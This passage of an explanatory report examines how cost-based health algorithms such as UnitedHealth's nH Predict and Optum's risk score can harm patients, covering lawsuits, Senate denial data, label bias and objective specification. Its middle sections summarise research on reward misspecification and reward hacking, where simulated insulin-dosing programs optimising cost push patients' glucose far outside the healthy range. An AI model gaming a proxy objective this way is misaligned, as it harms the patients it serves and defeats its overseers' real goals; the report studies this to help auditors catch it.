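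However, the target appeared in a document listing one case manager's performance goals, and a presentation to staff tracked monthly results. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired in 2023, said managers held her personally to the 3 percent target and then to the 1 percent target. She said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. Two other former case managers, who spoke anonymously, also described pressure to follow the projected dates. All three had left the company, but the written goals support their accounts.

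Some former employees thought the tool itself was useful. They said it helped them understand what patients needed, and one pointed out that most people want to go home, where they have a lower risk of infection. They objected to managers treating its estimates as deadlines.

### Why an accurate average makes a poor limit

For a patient with records x, a model of this kind estimates the average stay L of similar patients:

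m(x) = E[L | X = x]

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 18 days doesn't tell us how many of these patients need longer, or how much longer.

Suppose five patients have identical records and need 8, 10, 12, 15 and 45 days to recover. An estimate of 18 days matches their average exactly. If the insurer stops paying after day 18, the first four lose nothing because they have already gone home. The fifth loses 27 days of coverage, which saves the insurer roughly $18,400 at traditional Medicare's average rate of about $683 a day.

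An estimate can still help an insurer find stays that have gone on too long. Nursing facilities earn more when patients stay longer, so a patient who is still there on day 25 after an 18-day estimate may no longer need skilled care. The estimate is a reason to examine the patient, and the examination has to determine whether he is ready to leave.

Gene Lokken's case shows how a patient's recovery can depart from the usual course. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that his estate and another family filed against UnitedHealth, Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He was so weak that he entered a nursing facility as a hospice patient. He spent about a month without physical activity while the bones healed, and then began to improve. On 24 June his doctor replaced the splint with a removable boot and let him start putting weight on the leg.

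UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 July until about 20 July. It said more days in the facility were "not medically necessary", but the therapist's notes recorded paralysis and weakness. UnitedHealthcare rejected an appeal, saying he could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the facility in July 2023.

Two and a half weeks might be enough for many people with a broken leg, but Lokken was 91, had recently seemed to be dying, and was starting again after weeks in bed. A database of six million people may contain few patients like him, and even an accurate average for those few would not show how he was progressing in July.

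The complaint does not include an nH Predict estimate for Lokken, so it does not show that payment stopped on the predicted day. The family's costs were also more than the insurer could have owed. Traditional Medicare covers at most 100 days, so if his covered days began on 1 July, about 80 remained when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. Those days would have been covered only while he still needed skilled care.

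UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that records show the fractures, that Lokken had physical therapy in early July, and that the company did not cover his care after the refusal. It denies wrongdoing and says the company lacks the knowledge to confirm much of the family's account.

### How this differs from a cost label

The Optum risk score had its cost objective in the training label. nH Predict was apparently trained to predict days of care, which is closer to what a discharge planner wants to know. The pressure to save money comes later, when managers expect staff to keep stays close to the estimate and insurers gain from each day they don't pay for.

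The two cases therefore need different remedies. In the test of the Optum score, a new label removed most of the racial gap in health. A better label for nH Predict, such as the number of days until a patient could safely leave, would correct for earlier patients who left because they could not pay. But it would not help a patient who needs 45 days when the average is 18, as long as a case manager risks her job by asking for the extra 27 days.

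Removing the staff target would not correct the records either. But the same estimate would do much less harm if staff used it only to book a home nurse or order a walking frame, and reviewed each patient's condition before ending payment.

### Denial rates in the Senate report

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides the broadest documentary evidence. The staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. All three insurers refused prior authorization for post-acute care much more often than for other services.

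| Insurer | Post-acute denial rate in 2022, compared with its rate for all services | Change during the period |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | About 3 times as high | Post-acute denial rate rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022 |
| CVS | About 3 times as high | Rate fairly stable, but 57.5% more post-acute requests needed approval |
| Humana | Over 16 times as high | Denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose 54% from 2020 to 2022 |

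UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021. Its rate for all services changed little, from 7.3 percent in 2019 to 7.6 percent in 2022, so the published overall rate did not show the increase. The rate for skilled nursing facilities rose most steeply, from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests.

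The timing suggests that naviHealth's arrival contributed, but several things changed at once. UnitedHealthcare was testing other software in 2021, including a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to committee minutes, testing produced more denials because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Insurers had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic. UnitedHealthcare was also expanding its home health business, and it told the subcommittee that patients had come to prefer care at home.

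In addition, these rates measure refusals to approve care that a provider requested, not the end of payment during a stay, whereas the 1 percent target concerned how long patients remained in a facility. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022, however, connects nH Predict to admissions. It describes a coordinator completing the tool "to determine optimal" placement and then issuing an authorization. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

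The most useful evidence would be the share of patients whose coverage ended on or just after the predicted day, and their condition at the time. UnitedHealth could calculate that share from its own records, but neither the Senate report nor Ross and Herman's series gives it.

The papers show more directly that insurers considered savings when they designed review systems. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought should be refused. In 2022, CVS set aside a plan to require approval less often because it would lose too much in savings. A UnitedHealthcare group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes early, or to refuse care where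 it expected no challenge.

The investigators learned less about Humana's software. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, but the evidence did not show how much Humana relied on automation or predictions to refuse requests.

### What UnitedHealth says

UnitedHealth has consistently denied that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is used to inform patients, families and facilities about the help a patient may need, and that medical directors refuse care based only on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. A naviHealth spokesperson said length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only", according to the Becker's article *Feds to limit predictive tools for Medicare Advantage*.

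That account matches the documents on who makes the final decision. It is harder to reconcile with Walter's case, in which a medical director cited the estimate as grounds for ending coverage, and with a performance goal based on the estimate. UnitedHealth replies that it does not tie coverage decisions to any single performance measure. It is still unknown how many refusals would have been approvals without the tool.

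### The lawsuits

Lokken's estate and the family of Dale Tetzloff sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company replaced doctors' judgement with nH Predict and disciplined employees who departed from its estimates. They also allege a 90 percent error rate, and a later section examines what that figure means. Much of the complaint's description of the tool cites Ross and Herman's reporting, so that part does not independently confirm it.

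In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims. Federal law overrode several of the state-law claims, according to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing survived. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that both depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case may therefore reveal how the company used the tool without settling whether the tool was accurate.

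UnitedHealth asked to begin with evidence about the named patients only, but the court refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce the performance and pay records of care coordinators and medical directors, papers on the savings expected from buying naviHealth, and all documents analysing or discussing nH Predict, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth also had to identify the staff involved in refusals for 300 members of the proposed class.

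The judge did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's source code or its underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn more about the pressure on staff than about how the software reaches its estimates. The court moved the deadline for the documents it did require to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, it granted UnitedHealth's request for another short extension.

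The plaintiffs want to recover more than the cost of refused care. Their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid as much if they had known how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. UnitedHealth responded with a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the defence came too late, but the court allowed it on 1 September 2026. UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days later.

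In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. The court expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and required the parties to propose changes to the other dates.

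A separate suit against Humana, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, makes similar allegations about nH Predict. In August 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let the plaintiffs pursue claims including breach of contract and fraud, according to Becker's. Humana answered the complaint that September. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists a scheduling order of 17 July 2026 as the latest major filing.

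## Four ways a cost objective leads to harm

A cost objective can harm patients in at least four ways, and the Optum score and nH Predict illustrate two of them. One system can have several of these problems at once, so an auditor who rules out one still has to check for the others. The worked examples in this section use invented figures.

### Equal cost can hide unequal need

Suppose a patient's yearly spending depends on how ill they are and on how much of the care they need they actually get:

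cost = access × need × price

Need is the number of chronic conditions a patient has, price is the cost of fully treating one condition for a year, and access is the share of needed care that the patient receives. Suppose the price is $2,000 and a health plan offers care management to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. Even if the model predicts costs exactly, a patient with full access qualifies with five conditions, while a patient with access of 0.8 costs only $1,600 per condition and reaches the threshold at 10,000 / 1,600 = 6.25 conditions, so he must have seven to qualify.

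A patient qualifies at threshold T when their need reaches T / (access × price), so halving access doubles the need a patient must have to qualify. This formula would produce the gap in chronic conditions seen at the Optum programme's cut-off if Black patients had an access value of about 0.79.

The access term covers every influence on spending other than illness. One patient may cost more than another because her local hospital charges higher prices, or because her doctor orders tests that do her no good. Lower spending on one group therefore does not prove that it gets too little care, since the other group may be getting too much. Either way, ranking by cost gives equally ill people different ranks.

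Collecting more records from the underserved group would not help much, because every new record would have the same skewed label. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of missing records and wrong labels using seven standard datasets. They deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group's training records and changed a share of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the models on unaltered data. Wrong labels caused more discrimination than missing records, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. Only two of the datasets were medical, and neither concerned the allocation of care. An insurer would also struggle to repeat the test, because its test records come from the same claims as its training records and so have the same skewed labels.

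An auditor can find this problem by repeating the comparison that exposed it in the Optum score. If patients with the same score have equal costs but one group is sicker, the problem is the label. This test works only if the measure of sickness doesn't also depend on access to care. Suppose doctors also diagnose only 80 percent of the conditions of the patient with poor access. His 6.25 conditions then appear in the records as 5, the same number as the other patient's, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. Laboratory results avoid part of this problem, but they exist only for people who have been tested.

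### High risk is not high benefit

Even a perfect measure of need would not identify the patients whom a programme can help. Let r₀ be a patient's chance of going into hospital without the programme and r₁ the chance with it. Then:

benefit = r₀ − r₁

A risk score estimates only r₀. One patient might have a 60 percent risk of admission that the programme would reduce to 55 percent, while another has a 30 percent risk that it would reduce to 15 percent. A plan that ranks by risk gives the place to the first patient. Filling 100 places with patients like her would prevent 5 admissions, compared with 15 for patients like the second.

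The mistake also costs money. Suppose the programme costs $1,500 per person and an admission costs $15,000. Enrolling the first patient saves an average of $750 in hospital care, so the plan loses $750. Enrolling the second saves an average of $2,250, so the plan gains $750. Even a payer that cares only about its budget should therefore want to know how much each patient would benefit from the programme.

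Risk is still useful because it sets an upper limit on benefit. A programme cannot lower a 3 percent risk of hospital admission by more than 3 percentage points, so a plan can safely skip people who are very unlikely to be admitted. Among people at higher risk, rankings by risk and by benefit can differ greatly.

The best-known test of a programme for high-cost patients took place in Camden, New Jersey. The Camden Coalition sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit patients after they left hospital, go with them to doctors' appointments, and help them manage their medicines and apply for benefits. Eligible patients had been in hospital at least twice in about six months, had at least two chronic conditions, and faced other difficulties such as homelessness or drug use. They made up less than half a percent of the city's population but accounted for 11 percent of its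 hospital spending.

Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (*Health Care Hotspotting*, 2020) randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of the programme group returned to hospital, compared with 61.7 percent of the control group. After adjustment for age, past admissions and other characteristics, the programme group's rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Hospitals received about $18,000 per patient in both groups, so the programme did not save money on hospital care.

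Admissions in the programme group fell by 38 points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but the control group's admissions fell by a similar amount. Without a control group, the programme would have looked like a success. Patients had entered the trial during an unusually bad period, and such periods tend to end with or without nurse visits. This regression to the mean affects any programme that selects people because their recent costs were high.

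The trial is strong evidence against assuming that high-cost patients will benefit, but weaker evidence about whom to choose instead. It compared one programme with usual care, not two ways of selecting patients. The confidence interval includes a 5-point benefit, the same as in the example of the patient at 60 percent risk. Patients with two admissions in the previous year also gained no more than patients with three or more, so the trial gives no evidence that choosing somewhat less frequent users would have worked better.

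A later analysis suggests that patients' willingness or ability to take part matters. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict which patients would engage with the programme, using only facts known before randomisation. Among the 20 percent of patients predicted most likely to engage, 19.0 percent of those in the programme returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2 percent of controls. The difference at 180 days was similar in size (53.2 and 66.2 percent), but chance could explain it.

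These patients had fewer earlier admissions than the whole sample, an average of 2.0 compared with 2.7. But without the programme they returned to hospital slightly more often than the average control patient (66.2 percent compared with 61.7 percent within 180 days), so if the benefit was real, lower risk does not explain it. The subset had only 156 people, and some of the researchers worked for the Coalition. The analysis was also one of three new analyses of the trial that the Coalition published in 2023, according to the Camden Coalition's *Randomized controlled trial* page. When researchers analyse the same data in several ways, some differences will appear by chance.

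Some programmes try to predict benefit directly. DuBard and Jackson (2018), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, describe an "Impactability Score" that North Carolina's Medicaid care managers used to estimate achievable savings for each patient. This kind of score distinguishes benefit from risk, but it still measures benefit in dollars. If a care manager gets an underserved woman her first appointment with a kidney specialist, spending on her care may rise, and she would count as a failure under a savings score. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, warn that it is also hard to tailor such a score to a specific programme and population.

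A risk model's accuracy and a fall in admissions after enrolment do not show that the programme helped anyone, so an auditor should be suspicious if a vendor offers only these as evidence. The auditor should ask for a comparison of similar patients with and without the programme, broken down by level of risk. If the benefit does not rise with the risk score, the plan has no good reason to give places to the highest-scoring patients first.

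### What the objective leaves out gets worse

In the first two mechanisms, the system ranks patients badly. Harm can also come from people or software working hard towards an incomplete goal.

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. A worker has several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a case manager spends h₁ hours arranging prompt discharges, which her employer can count, and h₂ hours checking whether patients can manage at home, which it cannot. She earns a bonus b for each hour of the first task, and her total hours have a personal cost c, in tiredness and lost free time. She therefore chooses her hours to maximise:

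b × h₁ − c(h₁ + h₂)

If she moves an hour from checking to discharges, she earns a bonus of b and works the same total hours. She therefore stops checking, however small the bonus is.

Now suppose the value of her work is √(h₁ × h₂), so that discharges are worthless unless somebody checks that they are safe. On a flat salary she works 40 hours and is willing to split them evenly, for a value of 20. With a bonus she works 45 hours, all on discharges, and the value falls to zero even though her employer sees more hours and more discharges. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that when an employer cannot measure an important task, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus for the task it can measure.

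The result holds only if the two tasks compete for the same hours and the worker has no preference between them. A nurse who cares about her patients will give up some of the bonus to keep checking, so in practice a bonus shifts some effort to the rewarded task but seldom all of it. naviHealth's 1 percent target resembles the model because it counted days in a facility and not patients' condition when they left. If one of the company's other measures tracked recovery, case managers would have had less reason to neglect it.

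Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a related result about software. In their model, the world has L attributes that people value, and more of any of them is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A designer gives the system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system optimizes that objective as far as it can.

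Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could then lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet.

A small version of one of their examples shows the effect on total value. A health plan produces savings s and recovery h, where neither is negative and s² + h² is at most 100. People value s + h, but the plan's software maximises only s.

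| Savings | Recovery | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The plan starts with slightly too little saving, so the first increases in savings raise the total. After savings pass 7.07, each further increase loses more in recovery than it is worth. The savings figure keeps rising throughout, so a manager who watches only that figure cannot see where the harm begins.

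Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reducing an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always a disaster, and their second theorem gives conditions under which it is. They proved that the system will eventually push total value down to or below any level u, however low, if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Second, for every u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The second condition holds, for example, when the total is the sum of the values of the attributes and each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses.

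Health care meets these conditions only in part. Coverage law, doctors and appeals limit how badly an insurer can treat a patient. A score such as Optum's only makes predictions, so if anything is maximising savings, it is the organisation that uses the score. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss is avoidable if the system does not change the attributes the objective omits, or if people revise the objective before the system has moved far.

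Giving savings even a small weight, as a means of paying for better care, may be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small weight on an intermediate stage causes severe misalignment. An agent earns a large reward M for reaching its real goal, then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designer mistakenly also gives it M/20 for each step it spends at an intermediate stage. If a full cycle takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of M/100 per step, while waiting at the intermediate stage earns M/20, so an agent that maximises its average reward never leaves that stage. The example is artificial, but it shows that the size of an error in an objective does not reliably predict the size of the resulting harm.

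#### The insulin simulations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested a cost objective in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a program reads a patient's blood glucose and decides how much insulin to give. They trained the program to prioritize the cost of insulin, then scored it on a standard measure of the patient's health risk. They compared it with a baseline program that imitated an existing automatic insulin controller. Under the baseline, the cost objective and the health measure were positively correlated, so a designer looking at past data could have thought cost was a reasonable proxy for health.

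| How the program chose doses | Health score, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −72.6 |
| Cost objective alone | −599.0 |
| Cost objective, with a penalty for choosing different doses from the baseline | −74.8 |
| Cost objective, with a penalty for reaching different glucose levels and doses from the baseline | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

The program that pursued cost alone did about eight times as badly as the baseline. The penalties in the middle rows partly explain why. Limiting how far each dose could depart from the baseline's dose did not improve on the baseline. A program can give slightly less insulin each time, so no single decision looks strange, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Limiting the drift itself worked much better. An auditor who reviews a sample of individual decisions in a real system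 could miss the same kind of harm, and should also follow what happens to patients over time.

An earlier experiment with the same simulator measured how a health objective can raise costs, so it is not evidence that a cost objective damages health. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained their program on health risk and treated the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, as the true goal. Larger models lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar further than smaller ones but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the larger models' treatment cost more overall. Patients who pay for their own insulin might reasonably prefer the cheaper plan. An objective can lead to worse results on whichever goal the designer omits, which is a good argument for openly including cost alongside health.

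It may be possible to repair a bad objective without starting again. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) began with an insulin task in which a cost objective led the program to sacrifice the patient's health. They compared its behaviour with that of a safer program, recorded which was preferable, and used those judgements to correct the objective. This worked better on the task than every alternative they tried. However, when they trained the program on the repaired objective for longer, the patient's health eventually got worse again. The judgements came from a simulation that used the true health measure, and real reviewers would make more mistakes.

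All three teams chose a faulty objective on purpose, so their results are not evidence of how often insurers or hospitals do the same. They do show that a proxy can track health well in past data and fail once a program starts to optimise it. After launch, an auditor should look for savings that improve while outcomes outside the objective, such as falls, returns to hospital or the ability to walk, get worse. A correlation between the proxy and health before launch cannot rule this out.

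### Past denials enter the training data

A system's decisions can also change the records its developers later use to train it. Suppose patients need from 10 to 40 days in a nursing facility, spread evenly, with an average of 25. An insurer trains a model on full stays and stops paying at the predicted average. Patients who need less time go home when they are ready, and the rest leave on day 25. The insurer then retrains the model on these shorter stays and uses the new, lower average as its next limit.

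If the current limit is c, a share (c − 10)/30 of patients leave before it, and they leave an average of (c − 10)/2 days early. Multiplying the two gives the gap between the limit and the average recorded stay, so the next limit is:

c − (c − 10)² / 60

| Round | Limit in days | Patients who need longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 21.3 | 63% |
| 3 | 19.1 | 70% |
| 4 | 17.7 | 74% |

Patients' needs are the same in every round, but unless something interrupts the process, the limit keeps falling towards 10 days, the shortest stay that anyone needs. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, and might even encourage the insurer to continue. After each new limit, recorded stays are shorter than the model predicted, so its predictions appear too long.

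This is an illustration, and there is no public evidence that anyone retrained nH Predict this way. In practice, some patients win appeals or pay for more days themselves, which would partly limit the spiral. If one patient in ten, chosen at random, stayed as long as needed and the records included the whole stay, the limit would settle at about 17.2 days, still nearly eight days below the average need.

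A shorter average stay does not prove harm. Given how Medicare pays nursing facilities, the original stays may have been too long, and the first round of cuts might have removed only days that nobody needed. But nothing in the formula would stop the cuts once those days were gone, so an insurer would need separate evidence of when patients were ready to leave.

The same loop can occur wherever earlier decisions supply the data for new models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a normal feature of automated decision systems, which learn from past decisions and outcomes and then influence later decisions. Ceccon and colleagues write that labels produced partly by software are especially likely to reinforce existing bias. In prior authorization, the records also cannot show what a refused treatment would have achieved,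 because the patient never received it.

Refusals can also affect whether a patient qualifies for a different programme. The plan described earlier offers care management to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. If a woman's care would normally cost $11,000 and the insurer refuses $1,500 of it, her recorded spending is $9,500. A model trained on spending may then place her below the threshold the following year, although she is no healthier and has received less treatment.

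An auditor can look for this loop in the distribution of stay lengths. Recovery times vary, so a cluster of stays at the predicted length suggests that coverage decisions are ending them. In the first round of the example, half of all recorded stays end on exactly day 25. Another warning sign is that the average prediction falls with each retraining while patients arrive as ill as before. To tell recovery from refused coverage, the auditor needs to know why each stay ended. A plan that does not record the reason should not use those stays to train its next model.

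## Writing down what the system should achieve

An auditor can look for these problems only if the system's owners have stated what it is for. "Find our high-risk members" is too vague, because it could describe a model that predicts spending, hospital admissions or deaths. A useful specification names the target precisely enough that someone could later show the system misses it.

### The specification, step by step

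The owners should write the specification before anyone trains or buys a model. In the example of the 58-year-old woman with diabetes, the owners would be the people who run the care management programme that might help her.

1. Name the decision. For example: "Each month we offer 200 places to members with at least two chronic conditions, and everyone else keeps their ordinary care." This settles who acts, how many people can benefit and whom the model has to score. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists the group to be scored, the target and the inputs as the three main choices in setting up a prediction problem.
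2. Name the target without mentioning any data. For this programme, it might be the number of days of serious illness that a place would spare a member over the next year. Obermeyer and Mullainathan, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, suggest asking how we would get the data if money were no object. Here, the plan would assign places at random and examine every patient a year later. Few plans will do that, but the answer describes what a cheaper label has to approximate.
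3. List candidate labels, including some that the plan would have to start collecting.
4. State how each label departs from the target, and for whom. Spending, for instance, is too low for members who live far from a clinic.
5. Choose a label and write down why, including how much weight cost gets.
6. Record what would show that the choice was wrong, with a number, a date and a person responsible. One entry might be: "If rural members have over 10 percent more uncontrolled conditions than urban members with the same score, we stop using this label."

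The fourth step can stop a bad project early. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could focus on those likely to leave soon. The model learned that patients from poorer neighbourhoods tended to stay longer. It would have directed help with discharge away from them, and the hospital never used it.

Without a written target, a team can easily redefine its goal as whatever its data can predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe this happening at a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. One of the two researchers spent six months on the data science team. The company wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and staff agreed that a good lead was one a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions,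 so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about 10 percent of leads and only as overlapping ranges. After somebody pointed out that dealers usually financed people with scores above 500, the task became predicting which leads had scores above 500.

The best model did slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project. Afterwards, a business analyst blamed the failure on how hard it was to tell low credit scores apart, and no longer mentioned how hard it was to define a good lead. Passi and Barocas call this series of substitutions a chain of proxies. The project they describe in detail was in another industry, but they saw similar patterns in the company's other projects.

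Care management has its own chain of substitutions, in which need stands in for benefit, risk for need, and next year's spending for risk. Each substitution sounds reasonable by itself. If the specification lists them all, a nurse or an auditor can object to a particular one. In slides on the Optum study, Mullainathan (2021) asks why anyone chose to predict cost rather than health. The fieldwork suggests this is because teams tend to predict what they already have data on.

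### Three ways to write the objective

Let C be what the plan spends on care and H the health that patients get from it, measured in years of healthy life. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health counts as less. The owners could choose any of these objectives:

- minimise C
- minimise C, subject to H ≥ h
- maximise λH − C

Here h is the lowest acceptable level of health, and λ is the value in dollars of a year of healthy life.

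Suppose two patients in a nursing facility, Anna and Ben, each want five more days there, at a total cost of $2,500 per patient. The extra days would give Anna 0.04 of a year of healthy life, or about two weeks, and Ben 0.005, or about two days. If a year of healthy life is valued at $100,000, Anna's gain is worth $4,000 and Ben's is worth $500, so only Anna's days are worth their cost. A plan that only minimises cost would refuse both patients, and would refuse Anna even if her five days cost a dollar.

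| Objective | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise cost | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minimise cost, but patients may lose no more than 0.025 years on average | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minimise cost, but no patient may lose more than 0.01 years | Pay | Refuse |
| Maximise value minus cost, at $100,000 a year | Pay | Refuse |
| Maximise value minus cost, at $50,000 a year | Refuse | Refuse |

A health floor protects Anna only if it applies to each patient. If the plan refuses both requests, the average loss is 0.0225 years, which meets a floor set for the average because Ben loses so little. A floor for each patient is safer, but the plan then has to estimate every patient's outcome, and it still has a reason to cut any care beyond what the floor requires.

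A floor also implies a price for health, even if nobody writes one down. If raising the floor by 0.01 years would cost the plan another $1,000, then the plan is declining to buy more health at $100,000 per year gained. Maximising value minus cost makes this price explicit. It also reflects a good reason to control cost, which is that money spent on one patient can't be spent on another. If the plan has only $2,500 left and spends it on Ben, Anna loses far more than he gains.

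Choosing λ and estimating H are both difficult. The break-even gain in this example is 0.025 years, about nine days of healthy life, and a model is unlikely to estimate one patient's gain from rehabilitation that precisely. The choice of λ also depends on who makes it. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the policymaker's view of social welfare from the private objective of whoever designs the algorithm. As with an approval threshold, an insurer that counts only its own costs will probably set λ too low.

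### Where the law has already set the target

The designer may not be free to make this trade-off in Medicare coverage decisions. Under section 1862 of the Social Security Act, Medicare generally pays for treatment only if it is "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". This test doesn't depend on whether the health gained is worth the money.

Section 1182 of the same law, which Congress added in 2010, restricts the use of cost per year of healthy life. It bars the Secretary of Health and Human Services from using quality-adjusted life years, or similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability, as a threshold for Medicare coverage, payment or incentive programmes. The concern is that if a disabled person's year counts as 0.6, extending their life by a year looks less valuable than doing the same for somebody else. The ban doesn't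 cover private insurers, but Medicare Advantage plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, so they can't substitute a stricter test of their own.

The target for such a decision is therefore the coverage rule itself. For a nursing facility, the main question is whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or therapy that he can practically get only as an inpatient. Under its regulations, Medicare also covers skilled care that keeps a patient from getting worse, even if he will never improve. Ben may be entitled to his five days under this rule, although he doesn't get them under the formula. Anna might not be entitled to hers if all she needs is help with washing and dressing, which Medicare doesn't count as skilled care.

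Cost can still influence which requests a plan chooses to check, how many reviewers it hires and what prices it negotiates. A plan also has more freedom over extra services such as care management, because no coverage rule entitles a particular member to receive them.

The record of past approvals and refusals is an obvious label for a coverage rule, but it can be wrong in two ways. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes a gap between the label and the quantity of interest from bias in the people who supplied the labels, and notes that the two often occur together. A past refusal may reflect a missing form, which has little to do with medical need, or a reviewer under pressure to save money. A better label would be a fresh judgement by clinicians who see the full record but not the price or the earlier decision. At least two should judge each case so the plan can see how often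 they disagree.

### Judging a label before training on it

Social scientists have long used methods for measuring things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or poverty. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these methods to computer systems. They treat the target as a *construct* and ask for several kinds of evidence that a measurement captures it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises these kinds of evidence, which work well as questions about a label. For spending as a measure of need, the answers would be roughly as follows.

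| Kind of validity | Question | Answer for spending |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover all of the target? | No, it leaves out untreated illness |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the target? | Yes, on average |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Yes, access to care and local prices |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Yes, such as hospital admissions |
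| Hypothesis | Does it fit what we already know? | Partly, since equally ill groups can differ in cost |

A team that ran only the easy checks would approve spending as the label. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* describes the test for predictive validity as simply checking whether the proposed label predicts related outcomes. Spending passes that test because sicker patients usually cost more. A team should therefore repeat each check within the groups it named in step 4.

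Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured label is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a formal definition. Let T be the target, L the label, X a patient's records and A their group, and let m = E[L | X, A] be the best possible prediction of the label. The label is biased if, for two groups a and b:

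E[T | m, A = a] ≠ E[T | m, A = b]

In other words, even a perfect model of the label is not calibrated across the groups for the target.

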